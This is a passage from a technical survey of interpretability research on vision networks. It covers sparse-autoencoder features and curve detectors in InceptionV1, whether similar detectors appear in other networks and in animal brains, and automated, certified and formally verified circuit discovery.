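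The claim that the ten neurons are pure holds up better. 3b:359 wasn't one of the ten, so its split isn't evidence against that claim. Some of the learned features also responded to drawn curves much as the known neurons did, although the autoencoder could have learned other directions. This mildly supports treating those neurons as features in their own right.

But the earlier dispute about purity concerned the weak responses of 3b:379, and drawn curves can't settle it. Superposition makes these responses more suspicious, since a neuron that carries a small part of some unrelated feature would fire weakly whenever that feature was present. An autoencoder could help here, because it splits a neuron's output into contributions from features:

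$$h_n \approx b_n+\sum_i f_i(\mathbf x)\,d_{i,n}.$$

A researcher could average each term over many photographs to see how much of 3b:379's output comes from curve features. That would replace one person's labels for faint curves with an independent measurement, although someone would still have to decide which features are curves. Gorton doesn't report this breakdown for any of the ten neurons.

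### Splitting a neuron by its inputs

In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) rewire the network itself, without an autoencoder, which comes closer to the "unfolding" that Olah and colleagues hoped for. They reason that if a channel detects two unrelated things, the signal for each should come from different channels in the previous layer.

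Their main example is channel 1660 in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, which responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers. For each class, they averaged how much every channel in the previous layer contributed to channel 1660. The two lists of contributions had a cosine similarity of 0.47, just below 0.5, the threshold under which they called a channel polysemantic.

They then made three copies of the channel. The first loses the incoming weights that matter mainly for cauliflowers, and the second loses those that matter mainly for clocks. The third keeps only the inputs that belong to neither. If $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_0$ are the contributions from clock, cauliflower and shared inputs, subtracting the third copy restores the original value:

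$$(s_1+s_0)+(s_2+s_0)-s_0=s_1+s_2+s_0.$$

The rest of the network therefore works as before. Across all channels in that layer that met the paper's definition of polysemantic, each new channel averaged 114% to 125% of the original activation on images of its own class, and −9% to −21% on images of the other. The test images came from a separate set, so the split wasn't just fitted to particular photographs.

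The method relies on class labels, so it could probably separate cars from cats in 4e:55. But cat faces and cat legs appear in photographs of the same classes, so averaging by class would blend their inputs. Double curves would be even harder to separate, since curves at either angle appear in almost every class. Hesse and colleagues expect the method to work better in later layers.

### Grouping features by symmetry

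Once an autoencoder has produced hundreds of features, someone has to sort them. Gorton's group crosscoder automates part of this by grouping the features of 3b by rotation and reflection. An ordinary *crosscoder*, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines it, encodes the activity of several layers into one shared list of features, then reconstructs each layer separately. Instead of several layers, Gorton used 3b's activity on 32 rotated and mirrored versions of an image. Since 3b has 480 channels, each feature's direction is a list of 32 × 480 = 15,360 numbers.

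The sampling has to follow each point as the image rotates, so that every version shows the same part of the picture. Gorton excluded points outside a central circle because rotation cuts off the corners. Gorton trained the crosscoder on the whole layer, which avoids the problem of features being divided between branches.

On a two-dimensional map of the features, one cluster, made up of corners and small indentations called divots, ranged continuously from angular to curved shapes. The families stood out more clearly than on a similar map from an ordinary autoencoder, but the comparison favours the crosscoder because its similarity score ignores rotation and reflection. For the ordinary autoencoder, Gorton compared the directions as they were, so two curves at different angles look different. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the score rather than the features. The separation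 of curves from lines and corners is more informative, because the score doesn't force it.

### Would a second run find the same features?

Training starts from random numbers, so two autoencoders trained on the same activity can learn different dictionaries. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, measured how different they are for several large vision models. They paired each direction $\mathbf d_i$ in one dictionary with a direction $\mathbf d'_{\pi(i)}$ in the other, choosing the pairing $\pi$ that gave the highest average similarity over all $m$ features:

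$$\text{stability}=\max_\pi\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\cos\bigl(\mathbf d_i,\mathbf d'_{\pi(i)}\bigr).$$

For DINOv2, a vision transformer, the average was about 0.5. The researchers interpret this as roughly half the features returning and the rest being new. The average alone can't establish that, since it would also be 0.5 if every feature had changed direction by 60°. Either way, a feature found in one run might not appear in the next.

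They proposed building every direction as a weighted average of real activity vectors, and reported much more stable dictionaries. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, argue that the improvement came instead from starting all the new autoencoders from the same dictionary, while the ordinary ones started from random dictionaries. They repeated the comparison on DINOv2 and gave an ordinary autoencoder the same fixed start. The distances below are averages of 1 minus the cosine, so lower values mean more similar dictionaries.

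| Autoencoder | Distance between two runs |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 |

When runs started from the same dictionary, the ordinary autoencoder was more stable than the archetypal one. That stability isn't evidence that the features are real either, because the runs were never far apart. Brzozowski and Chung argue that a better test is whether runs with different starting points move towards the same dictionary during training. In a small language model, ordinary autoencoders did this faster than archetypal ones. Their vision experiment used only photographs of rabbits, so its results may not hold for the whole model.

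*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the strengths $f_i(\mathbf x)$ for the same image often differ between runs, even when the directions seem fairly stable. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that larger dictionaries contain more units with a single meaning, so the number of such units someone finds depends partly on the dictionary size they chose.

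None of these studies tested InceptionV1, and Gorton doesn't report repeating the curve experiment from different random starts. The three autoencoders used for 3b:359 found similar single-curve features, but the autoencoders differed in their penalty, and the result covers only one neuron. The curve features' responses to drawings are good evidence that each detects a curve, but they don't show whether another run would find the same number of curve features, or features at the same angles.

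That expectation may be wrong if the angle of a curve is one continuous feature, as *Structuring Sparsity* argues. Gorton also mentions evidence that the curve features form a continuous surface. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, from Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, describes how autoencoders handle such shapes. In tests on artificial data, an autoencoder could cover a curved shape with many features that each represent one spot, or describe all of it with a few shared features. In real networks, Goodfire found features between these two extremes, which cover overlapping regions of different sizes. Goodfire also reports that most concepts in the vision models it studied have more than one dimension.

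On this view, the ten neurons and the features that fill the gaps in 3b could all be samples from a loop of angles. Two runs could then learn curve features at different angles, and both sets could be correct. A fairer test would compare all the directions that each run's curve features span, instead of matching the features one by one.

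## Do the same detectors form in other networks and in brains?

Most of the evidence about curve and dog-head circuits comes from one network from 2014. The findings would matter more if other networks, and perhaps animals, had the same detectors. The universality claim in *Zoom In* combines three claims that need different evidence:

- Similar responses: a unit in one system and a unit in another fire for many of the same images.
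- The same feature: both units detect the same property, such as a curve at one angle.
- The same circuit: both systems build that feature from the same earlier features, with weights arranged in the same way.

Two detectors can respond similarly but detect different features. Olah and colleagues give the example of a fur detector in one network and a dog-body detector in another. Suppose that 10 of every 100 photographs show a dog and another 2 show some other furry animal. If each detector either fires or doesn't, and neither makes mistakes, the correlation between their responses is 0.90.

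To show that two networks share a circuit, researchers would have to match features across several layers and then find the same pattern of weights connecting those features in both networks. Olah and colleagues had not done this by March 2020.

### Other convolutional networks

*Zoom In* shows curve detectors and *high-low frequency detectors* from four networks (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50). Olah and colleagues had also seen a couple of low-level features form in InceptionV3, in plain convolutional networks trained from scratch, and in models trained on Places365, a collection of scene images, instead of ImageNet. They didn't know whether these features were typical or exceptional. The essay doesn't report tuning curves or blind labels for the other networks, so its evidence for their curve detectors is much weaker than for InceptionV1's.

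The evidence for high-low frequency detectors is better because a follow-up article examined the weights. These neurons respond to fine detail on one side of their receptive field and a smooth or coarse pattern on the other. This contrast often occurs where a sharp object meets a blurred background, but a change in texture within one object can also excite them. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes 15 of them in layer 3a of InceptionV1, which together cover every direction.

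The strongest weights into these neurons come from two clusters of neurons in the previous layer, one for fine textures and one for coarse ones. To test whether the clusters were real, the researchers approximated the weight from each earlier neuron $c$ at each grid position $p$ with two shared patterns:

$$W_c(p) \approx u_c\,s_H(p) + v_c\,s_L(p), \qquad u_c,\,v_c \ge 0.$$

Here, $u_c$ and $v_c$ measure how much neuron $c$ belongs to the fine and coarse clusters, and $s_H$ and $s_L$ are the layouts of their weights. The two layouts turned out to be nearly opposite. If $s_L=s$ and $s_H=-s$, the detector's input is

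$$\sum_p s(p)\,\bigl(L(p)-H(p)\bigr),$$

where $L(p)$ and $H(p)$ are the total responses of the coarse and fine clusters at position $p$. For example, let $s$ be 1 on the left and −1 on the right, and let each cluster output 10 where its kind of texture is present. A picture that is smooth on the left and detailed on the right gives 10 + 10 = 20. The mirror image gives −20, and a uniform texture of either kind gives zero.

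The researchers found similar neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. They also repeated the weight analysis on AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, and each time found one fine and one coarse pattern, again with nearly opposite layouts. They set the number of patterns to two, but the method doesn't force one to be fine and the other coarse. InceptionV1's bottleneck might have made its patterns unusually clean, but similar patterns appeared in networks without that bottleneck.

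This is good evidence that several convolutional networks share a circuit, at least for one step between layers. The evidence is weaker for networks trained on other data. In a version of AlexNet trained on images of places, the researchers report only "candidate" detectors for three directions.

### A curve circuit in a vision transformer

A vision transformer is a harder test because it doesn't slide grids of weights over the whole picture at every layer. It cuts the picture into square patches and represents each as a list of numbers, called a *token*. Attention steps pass information between tokens, and other steps process each token separately. The network adds each step's result to a running total for each token, called the *residual stream*.

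*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes a way to find circuits in the residual stream. The method replaces the network's computation with a graph of features:

1. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer. Its features become the nodes of the graph, with an extra node for whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.
2. They average each feature's activation over all the tokens, so that a feature has one value per picture instead of hundreds.
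3. They choose a number $m$ to explain, such as the score for a class, and estimate how much each link between features in neighbouring layers contributes to it.
4. They keep the most important features in the last layer, then the earlier features that contribute most to those, and so on back to the first layer.

For a link from feature $u$ to feature $d$, the estimate is

$$I(u\to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u-u'),$$

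where $u'$ is the median value of $u$ over the dataset. Suppose $u$ is 3 above its median, each unit of $u$ adds 2 to $d$, and each unit of $d$ adds 0.5 to $m$. The link then contributes 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 3.

To find a curve circuit, the researchers set $m$ to the activation of L3#801, a feature in layer 3 that detects the upper half of a curve. Working backwards, they found that colour-contrast features in layer 0 feed into a line detector, L1#299. Line detectors then combine into a curve detector, L2#579, and curve and line detectors combine into L3#801. InceptionV1 also builds line detectors from contrast detectors and curve detectors from line detectors, and its 3b curve detectors combine earlier curve and line detectors. The researchers call the two circuits "mechanistically similar".

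The researchers tested the method on circuits for class predictions, using 1,500 ImageNet photographs. *Faithfulness* is the share of the network's class score that the circuit alone recovers. *Causality* is the average drop in the circuit's later features after the researchers remove earlier ones. Both measures are averages over circuits of different sizes. The figures below are for an ordinary vision transformer trained on labelled images.

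| Circuit | Faithfulness | Causality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random features | 30.2% | 35.6% |
| Selected neurons | 61.4% | Not measured |
| Selected features | 94.1% | 54.5% |

The selected features did much better than neurons. But removing random features also produced a causality score of 35.6%, so the links account for less than the full 54.5%. These experiments didn't test the curve circuit itself.

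The transformer's curve circuit has the same components as InceptionV1's, in the same order, but we don't know whether they have the same spatial layout. In InceptionV1, the most distinctive evidence is that the positive weights lie along the curve. Averaging over tokens discards the positions of the transformer's features. If three line features each fire in one patch, their averages are the same whether the lines form an arch or are scattered over the picture. The account of the transformer's circuit also doesn't mention inhibition from opposing curves.

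Another difficulty is that the residual stream carries features forward unchanged. The researchers found that strongly linked features often have similar directions, which they interpret as the network preserving a feature from one layer to the next. The link from L2#579 to L3#801 could therefore partly copy an existing curve feature rather than build a new one from smaller curves.

The order of the ingredients is also not very surprising, since almost any network that assembles curves from local pieces would probably detect lines first. A better test would be to look for details that a network could do without, such as inhibition from opposing curves.

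Even if the layout were the same, the transformer would have to implement it differently. A convolutional layer represents relative position in its weight grids. The transformer instead has features that respond to particular rows, columns or patches, and some of these contribute to L3#509, a feature for the left side of an object. Patch boundaries also limit an early corner detector, L0#5, which responds only when the corner fits inside a single patch.

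### Curves in monkey brains

Many neurons in the macaque visual area V4 respond to a particular curvature at a particular position around the centre of a shape. One neuron might respond most strongly to a sharp point at the upper left. In 2001, Pasupathy and Connor measured these responses with 362 stimuli made by rotating 51 simple shapes. In *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair showed the same stimuli to AlexNet.

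They described each unit with the model that Pasupathy and Connor had used for neurons. For a piece of outline with curvature $c$, in direction $a$ from the centre of the shape, the predicted response is proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(c-\mu_c)^2}{2\sigma_c^2}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{(a-\mu_a)^2}{2\sigma_a^2}\right).$$

The unit responds most strongly to curvature $\mu_c$ in direction $\mu_a$, and the two $\sigma$ parameters measure how far a stimulus can depart from these values and still excite it. The best AlexNet units had a correlation of almost 0.8 with the model's predictions, close to that of the best V4 neurons. In an untrained copy of AlexNet, only 14% of units exceeded 0.5 and none came near the highest correlations, so training seems important for this selectivity.

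A high correlation could still be misleading. Unit 113 in AlexNet's second convolutional layer scored 0.78, and the shapes it responded to most strongly all had a sharp point at the upper left. When Pospisil and colleagues moved the shapes 13 pixels to the left, the unit still responded at 87% of its maximum, but its pattern of responses across the shapes was almost unrelated to the earlier one. In photographs, it responded most to lines at one angle, a simpler feature than its V4-like responses to centred drawings suggested.

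V4 neurons mostly keep their preferences when a shape moves within their receptive field. In AlexNet, only units in the four deepest layers typically matched them in this. The best overall match was unit 3591 in layer FC7, near the network's output, which preferred a concavity near the top of a shape. But the best photograph excited the best-matching units in FC6 and FC7 about four to five times as much as the best simple shape, which suggests that these units also depend on colour, texture or other properties.

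This makes V4 neurons an imperfect counterpart to InceptionV1's curve detectors. Both represent the angle and curvature of outlines, but V4 neurons seem to do more than that. Each copy of a 3b curve detector responds to an arc in one place, while a V4 neuron's response tolerates some movement of the curve and depends on where the curve lies on the shape.

Pospisil and colleagues also compared single AlexNet units directly with 109 V4 neurons. The units predicted responses better than the curvature model for 53 neurons and worse for the other 56. Only 21 of these differences were significant, split almost equally between the units and the model. An AlexNet unit can therefore describe a V4 neuron about as well as a model designed for the purpose. This is strong evidence that the units and neurons respond similarly, but the study did not compare how the network and the brain build their detectors.

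### High-low frequency detectors in mice

Curve-sensitive neurons were already known in animals, so finding them in a network matched existing knowledge. Predicting a kind of neuron not yet known in animals would be more impressive, and Olah and colleagues thought a successful prediction would be extremely strong evidence for universality. Some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate.

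Mice appear to have something similar. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) showed mice 5,100 ImageNet photographs while recording from V1, the first visual area of the cortex. They trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's responses and used it to synthesise the image that should excite the neuron most. They also made 20 images that were as different from one another as possible while each keeping at least 85% of the predicted maximum response.

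This resembles feature visualization with a diversity term, except that the researchers could test the resulting images on real neurons. On average, the varied images produced 75% of the response that the most exciting image did, which is fairly close to the prediction.

For many neurons, the varied images had two distinct parts. The neuron responded to different crops of the same texture in one part but needed a fixed pattern in the other. The part that could vary had finer detail for 76.5% of the neurons tested.

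Ding and colleagues then took photographs of birds and replaced the bird and the background with striped patterns of different widths and angles. According to the predictive model, 99.1% of the neurons preferred crops that contained a boundary, and 39.2% preferred a boundary between stripes that differed only in fineness. Simulated simple cells, the classic edge detectors of V1, mostly preferred a single striped pattern. Andreas Tolias, one of the researchers, said in a University of Göttingen statement that the classic cells respond to edges between light and dark, while the neurons in this study respond to differences in texture or fineness, which help separate an object from its background.

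The mouse neurons closely resemble high-low frequency detectors but probably do not detect the same feature. InceptionV1's detectors combine general measures of fine and coarse texture, so neither side should need a fixed pattern. Ding and colleagues found that a description of the mouse neurons with one fixed part worked better than one in which both parts could vary. The bird experiment used the predictive model rather than live mice, so the neurons' preference for boundaries between fine and coarse stripes is less certain than their two-part structure.

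*Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports in its abstract that similar high-low frequency patterns strongly excite some artificial units. The same sentence suggests that universal visual representations govern both brains and artificial networks. The published paper's abstract doesn't contain that sentence.

To study the circuit, Ding and colleagues used a map of the connections between neurons in a mouse's visual cortex. They found that neurons tended to tolerate more variation than the neurons that send them input. This fits the idea that tolerance is built in stages, but it doesn't show that separate fine-texture and coarse-texture neurons send input to the two-part ones. The mouse results therefore partly support the prediction, although *Zoom In* didn't specify how close the match would have to be.

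### Left and right views of a head

Macaques have a series of brain areas, called *face patches*, that process faces. Neurons in the middle patches respond to faces seen from particular directions. Neurons in a later patch, AL, distinguish a profile from a frontal view but respond similarly to left and right profiles, a pattern called *mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning*. Neurons in AM, an even later patch, respond to a person's identity from any direction.

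In *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues looked for this pattern in AlexNet. They rendered 3D models of 225 objects from nine categories, including faces, cars and animals, each in nine views from one profile to the other in steps of 22.5°. Olah and colleagues had suggested this kind of stimulus for dog heads, though the study did not test InceptionV1.

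For each layer and object, Farzmahdi and colleagues made a table $D$ of how different the layer's activity was for every pair of views $j$ and $k$. They then calculated the correlation between this table and its mirror image:

$$M = \operatorname{corr}\bigl(D_{j,k},\;D_{j,\,10-k}\bigr).$$

If a layer responds identically to mirrored views but differently to the others, the table stays the same when flipped and $M$ is 1. For faces, chairs, airplanes, tools and animals, $M$ was below 0.1 throughout the convolutional layers, then jumped above 0.6 at fc6, the first layer whose units receive input from the whole picture. $M$ did not jump in an untrained AlexNet. In several other convolutional networks, $M$ also peaked where the network combines information from all positions, but a vision transformer did not show this pattern, so this tuning seems less universal than curve detection.

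The explanation has two steps. First, training makes the last convolutional layers roughly equivariant to reflection. If $f$ gives the layer's activation maps and $g$ flips a picture or map left to right, then $f(g(x))\approx g(f(x))$. Next, a later layer pools each map over all positions. Pooling $h$ ignores where the activity is, so

$$h(f(g(x))) \approx h(g(f(x))) = h(f(x)),$$

and the result is nearly the same for a picture and its mirror image.

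To find out why training has this effect, Farzmahdi and colleagues trained identical networks on small photographs of symmetrical objects and on house numbers, then tested them all on the 3D objects.

| Training data | Mirror-symmetric tuning for faces |
| --- | --- |
| Ten kinds of symmetrical object | High |
| House-number digits | Very low |
| Digits, with mirrored copies in the same class | High |
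| Digits, with mirrored copies in separate classes | Low |

The last two networks were trained on the same pictures, so only the labels can explain the difference. Tuning appeared when the task required the network to treat mirror images alike, even though its training pictures included no faces. Training on ImageNet imposes a similar requirement, because a dog has the same label whichever way it faces.

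This explanation is not the same as the left-right union proposed for dog heads. It needs each single channel to respond to a part, such as a nose in profile, in either direction. With separate channels for each direction, pooling alone isn't enough. Suppose a nose produces an activation of 9 at one of three positions, and the later layer takes the average:

| Channels | Averages for a left profile | Averages for a right profile |
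| --- | --- | --- |
| One for noses facing either way | 3 | 3 |
| One for each direction | 3, 0 | 0, 3 |

In the second row, a later neuron still has to add the two channels together, which is a union over cases. The explanations can all be true if the network uses a union to build channels that respond in either direction, then pools those channels across the picture.

But one experiment supports the simpler explanation that Olah and colleagues rejected for dog heads, that units respond to an object's parts regardless of how they are arranged. Farzmahdi and colleagues kept the patches of each picture that mattered most to a unit and shuffled them. The units largely kept their mirror-symmetric tuning, so the overall arrangement of the object contributed little to it.

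This shows that a network can treat left and right views alike without first building a complete head detector for each direction. It doesn't refute the dog-head circuit, because AlexNet's fc6 pools over the whole picture, while InceptionV1's dog-head neurons are in convolutional layers, where the weights from left-facing and right-facing heads extend in different directions.

The InceptionV1 neuron 4b:418, which appears to combine left-facing and right-facing heads, can also be compared with neurons in the face patches. If it responds less to heads facing the camera than to heads turned to either side, it resembles a neuron in AL rather than AM.

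## Can the finding and checking of circuits be automated?

The OpenAI group spent months on the ten curve detectors in 3b. InceptionV1's main layers have about 5,800 channels, so even at one month per ten channels, one team would need about 48 years to study them all.

Automated methods use a program to do most of the searching. The researcher picks a behaviour to explain, such as one neuron's response or the score for one class, and collects images that produce it. The program scores each component of the network by how much it contributes to the behaviour, removes the components with low scores, and runs the rest to check that they still produce the behaviour. Someone still has to work out what the remaining components do.

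### Pruning around one neuron

Engineers usually prune a network to make it smaller or faster. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* uses the same technique to isolate the part of a network that computes one neuron. If $f(\theta;x_i)$ is the neuron's response to image $x_i$ with all the weights $\theta$, the aim is to find a reduced set $\bar\theta$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|f(\theta;x_i)-f(\bar\theta;x_i)\bigr|,$$

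with a limit on how many weights stay. The method may keep a weight or set it to zero, but it may not retrain the network, since retraining could create a circuit that wasn't there before.

Trying every subset is impossible, so the method scores each grid of weights separately. Suppose a grid produces the values $a(x,y)$ at $N$ positions before the layer adds up the results from all its grids. The score that worked best is

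$$S=\frac1N\sum_{x,y}\left|a(x,y)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a(x,y)}\right|.$$

This multiplies what the grid contributes by how sensitive the neuron is to that contribution, which roughly estimates the effect of removing the grid.

The researchers pruned around 60 randomly chosen neurons in each of several networks, using 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They measured how well each neuron's responses after pruning correlated with its original responses. Pruning with scores that used the gradient preserved the responses better than pruning with scores based on the size of the weights. This matters for the curve circuit because the OpenAI group ranked earlier neurons by the size of their grids. However, the researchers pruned several layers at once, so the comparison doesn't show that size is a poor guide within a single layer.

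A very small part of the network can approximate some neurons' responses. AlexNet's conv3:56 depends on 12,864 grids, but 13 of them were enough to give responses highly correlated with the original ones. The reduced circuit seems mainly to detect a magenta dot right of centre, although the neuron's feature visualization looks much more complicated.

Correlation is a lenient test because it ignores changes in the overall strength of the response. The researchers also took its absolute value, so a pruned neuron that responded in exactly the opposite way to the original would get a perfect score.

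The result also depends on the images, because a grid that contributes nothing to any of them scores zero even if it matters for other images. For example, pruning the toy curve detector using only clean arcs at its preferred angle would remove its negative weights, because the line units behind them never fire for those arcs. The pruned detector would pass the test on arcs but respond much more strongly than the original to busy textures.

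### From neurons to classes

Later methods look for the circuit behind a whole visual concept. In *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) traced such circuits through *functional connectivity*, which is how activity in one layer depends on activity in another.

*Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* (Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle, 2025) extended the pruning approach to all 1,000 of AlexNet's output units, one for each ImageNet class. It scored the circuits by *circuit substitution accuracy*, a new measure meant to capture how well a circuit performs the output unit's original function. The conference abstract doesn't give a formula, but judging by the name, the measure is probably how accurately the network classifies images when the circuit's output replaces the unit's own.

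A median of 5.0% of the connections was enough to reach 85% of the unpruned network's score. With more connections, the score often exceeded the unpruned network's, peaking at a median of 188% of it with 13.3% of the connections. If the unpruned network scored 40%, for example, these scores would be 34% and 75%.

Andrade and colleagues suggest that the full network has to use inhibition to settle conflicts between competing pathways, and that pruning removes some of the competition. But a circuit that does almost twice as well as the original is not behaving like the original, so it may not accurately describe how AlexNet recognises the class, even if it detects that class well.

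### Patching connections in a vision transformer

*Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) looks for connections instead of neurons. Its method, Vi-CD, adapts a technique from language models to vision transformers. It treats the network as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks (which process each token separately). An edge represents what one node passes to a later one through the residual stream.

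To make the search manageable, they merge the inputs of all the attention heads in a layer. A transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads then has 2,041 edges of the kinds they list. Giving each head its own input would raise the total to 11,611.

The method then tests the edges by *activation patching*, which replaces activations from one run of the network with activations from another:

1. Take 128 photographs of a class that the network classifies correctly.
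2. Make a corrupted copy of each by cutting out the object and filling the hole with plausible background, a technique called *inpainting*.
3. Run the network on both versions and store what each node outputs.
4. Go through the edges in turn. Replace what each one carries for the original picture with what it carries for the corrupted one, and remove the edge from the circuit if the score for the class barely changes.

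Write $r_u(x)$ for the output of node $u$ on the original picture and $r_u(\tilde x)$ for its output on the corrupted one. If $i_{uv}$ is 1 for edges in the circuit and 0 for the rest, node $v$ receives

$$\sum_u\bigl[i_{uv}\,r_u(x)+(1-i_{uv})\,r_u(\tilde x)\bigr].$$

Suppose a node receives 5 from one earlier node and 2 from another, for a total of 7. With the object painted out of the image, it would receive 1 and 2. Patching the first edge replaces the 5 with 1 and lowers the total to 3, so that edge probably belongs in the circuit. Patching the second edge leaves the total at 7, so the method removes it.

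Żukowska and colleagues intend this, because they want to leave out anything the network gets from the background. But the removed edge still supplies its 2. A circuit with 10% of the edges therefore doesn't work on its own, since the other 90% still supply the values the network computes from the picture without the object. The percentage measures how much of the network carries information about the object, which may be much less than the network needs to classify it.

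They tested the method on ViT-B, a transformer trained on ImageNet labels, and on OpenCLIP, which learns to match images with text. *Faithfulness* here means the network's accuracy on pictures of the target class when only the circuit's edges carry the original activations. On ViT-B, the circuits reached almost perfect faithfulness with fewer than 10% of the edges, or about 200 by the count above. The best rival method, which estimates the importance of edges from gradients instead of testing each one, needed about ten times as many edges for comparable faithfulness. The main text describes circuits for every ImageNet class, but the appendix lists thresholds for only 20 classes.

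The edges have no labels, so the evidence that they are meaningful is indirect. The circuits for two corgi breeds shared more edges with each other than with the circuit for revolvers, which overlapped most with the circuits for rifles.

The strongest evidence comes from intervening on the circuits. Writing a word on a photograph can make OpenCLIP name the word instead of the object. Żukowska and colleagues found circuits for 13 such words and suppressed the activity that the text had added along them. They chose the strength of the intervention so that this attack succeeded about 90% less often, so the change in accuracy on clean photographs is more informative. Accuracy fell from 57.0% to 55.8% with the intervention for large text, but from 57.1% to 49.9% with the one for text around the border. Intervening on the same number of random edges reduced the attack's success much less.

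A random control also mattered in a second experiment, where the model had to match pictures with captions, some of which had been altered to mention weapons. The model wrongly chose altered captions 11.7% of the time. Suppressing the rifle circuit lowered this to 4.9%, but intervening on random edges also lowered it, to 8.8%. So more than 40% of the improvement didn't depend on having found the right edges.

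### Would other photographs give the same circuit?

Żukowska and colleagues also ran Vi-CD 20 times per class, each time with a different sample of 128 photographs. They compared two circuits $A$ and $B$ by their *Jaccard similarity*, the number of edges in both divided by the number in either:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

Circuits for the same class had similarity scores between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.6, two circuits of 200 edges share 150 of them. Using more photographs made the circuits more similar. Żukowska and colleagues attribute the remaining differences to redundancy, meaning that several overlapping circuits can do the same job, and suggest treating the result as a distribution over plausible circuits. Redundancy is a reasonable explanation, but a noisy search could produce the same differences.

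In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) try to guarantee that a circuit doesn't depend on the exact choice of photographs. Their method works with any search algorithm that selects which components belong to the circuit. For vision, they start with 50 photographs of a class, randomly delete each one with probability 0.6, and run the search on the 20 or so that remain. They repeat this 1,000 times. The method includes a component in the certified circuit if the search selects it in more than 95% of runs, and rules it out if the search selects it in less than 5%. Otherwise the method *abstains*, which also leaves the component out. Because the 1,000 deletions are only a sample of the possible ones, the method applies a statistical test that limits the chance of a mistake to 0.1%.

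The guarantee follows from the deletions. Suppose someone swaps one of the 50 photographs for another. The swap can affect only the runs in which that photograph survives, which is 40% of them. A component chosen in more than 95% of runs must therefore still be chosen in more than 55%, which is a majority. With deletion probability $p$ and voting threshold $\tau$, the majority survives $r$ changes if $\tau-(1-p^r)\ge\tfrac12$, so the largest guaranteed number is

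$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor.$$

For $\tau=0.95$ and $p=0.6$, this gives $r=1$, so the main vision results come with a guarantee against adding, removing or swapping a single photograph. Deleting 99% of the images in each run would raise $r$ to 59, but that would require far more than 50 photographs. With 1,000 photographs per class, circuits with this stronger guarantee still did better than ordinary ones.

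Anani and colleagues state that the certified circuit "provably remains unchanged" under such edits, but their proof shows only that the majority vote on each certified component stays the same. If support for a component fell from 96% to 56%, it would still have a majority, but the method would now abstain and drop it from the circuit.

The certified circuits were also smaller and apparently more accurate. The table gives results for ResNet-101, a large image classifier. The components were 3,840 channels, and the search kept those most relevant to the class. Each figure for a circuit is the best across all the sizes tried.

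| Test images | Whole network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| Objects in unusual settings (OOD-CV) | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| Photographs chosen to fool classifiers (ImageNet-A) | 7% | 60% | 94% |
| Objects from outside the 1,000 classes (ImageNet-O) | 81% | 93% | 98% |

On ImageNet, the certified circuits used 34% of the channels, compared with 70% for the ordinary ones. These circuits were tested on the same photographs used to find them.

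These accuracies are easy to misread because Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on pictures assigned to its own class. A crocodile circuit that output "crocodile" for every picture would score 100%. The ImageNet-O results suggest that the circuits behave somewhat like this. If those objects really are outside the 1,000 classes, none of the available labels is right, yet the circuits output the expected one 98% of the time. On ImageNet-A, the whole network is right 7% of the time and the circuits 94%, so the circuits don't reproduce the network's behaviour. Testing the crocodile circuit on pictures of other animals would show how much of its accuracy comes from recognising crocodiles.

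The size of the improvement also depends on the search algorithm and the network. When the search ranked channels by their average activation, accuracy on ImageNet rose only from 80% to 82%. In a vision transformer, certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about two percentage points.

The images of what the channels respond to are more encouraging. For digital watches, the certified channels responded to watch faces and dials, while many of the channels on which the method abstained responded to hands and wrists. But a component can be stable without being part of the concept. If every photograph of a watch showed a wrist, a wrist detector could receive nearly every vote.

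### Proving that a circuit matches the network

Testing a circuit on photographs leaves open how it behaves on pictures nobody tried. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, close part of this gap with *verifiers*, programs that calculate limits on what a network can output for every input in some region. They join the network to a copy containing only the circuit, feed both the same input, and ask the verifier to prove that their outputs never differ by more than a tolerance $\delta$. If $G$ is the network, $C$ the circuit and $Z$ the region, the property is

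$$\lVert f_C(z)-f_G(z)\rVert\le\delta\quad\text{for every } z\in Z.$$

The region consists of every picture whose pixels differ slightly from one of a few starting images. The search begins with the whole network and removes each component in turn if the verifier can prove that the property still holds without it.

Hadad and colleagues compared this with a version of the search that checks only the starting images. The last two columns show the share of circuits that stayed within the tolerance throughout the region.

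| Network's task | Components in the network | Average circuit, checked on images / proved | Held, checked on images | Held, proved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 16.5 / 19.2 | 46.5% | 100% |
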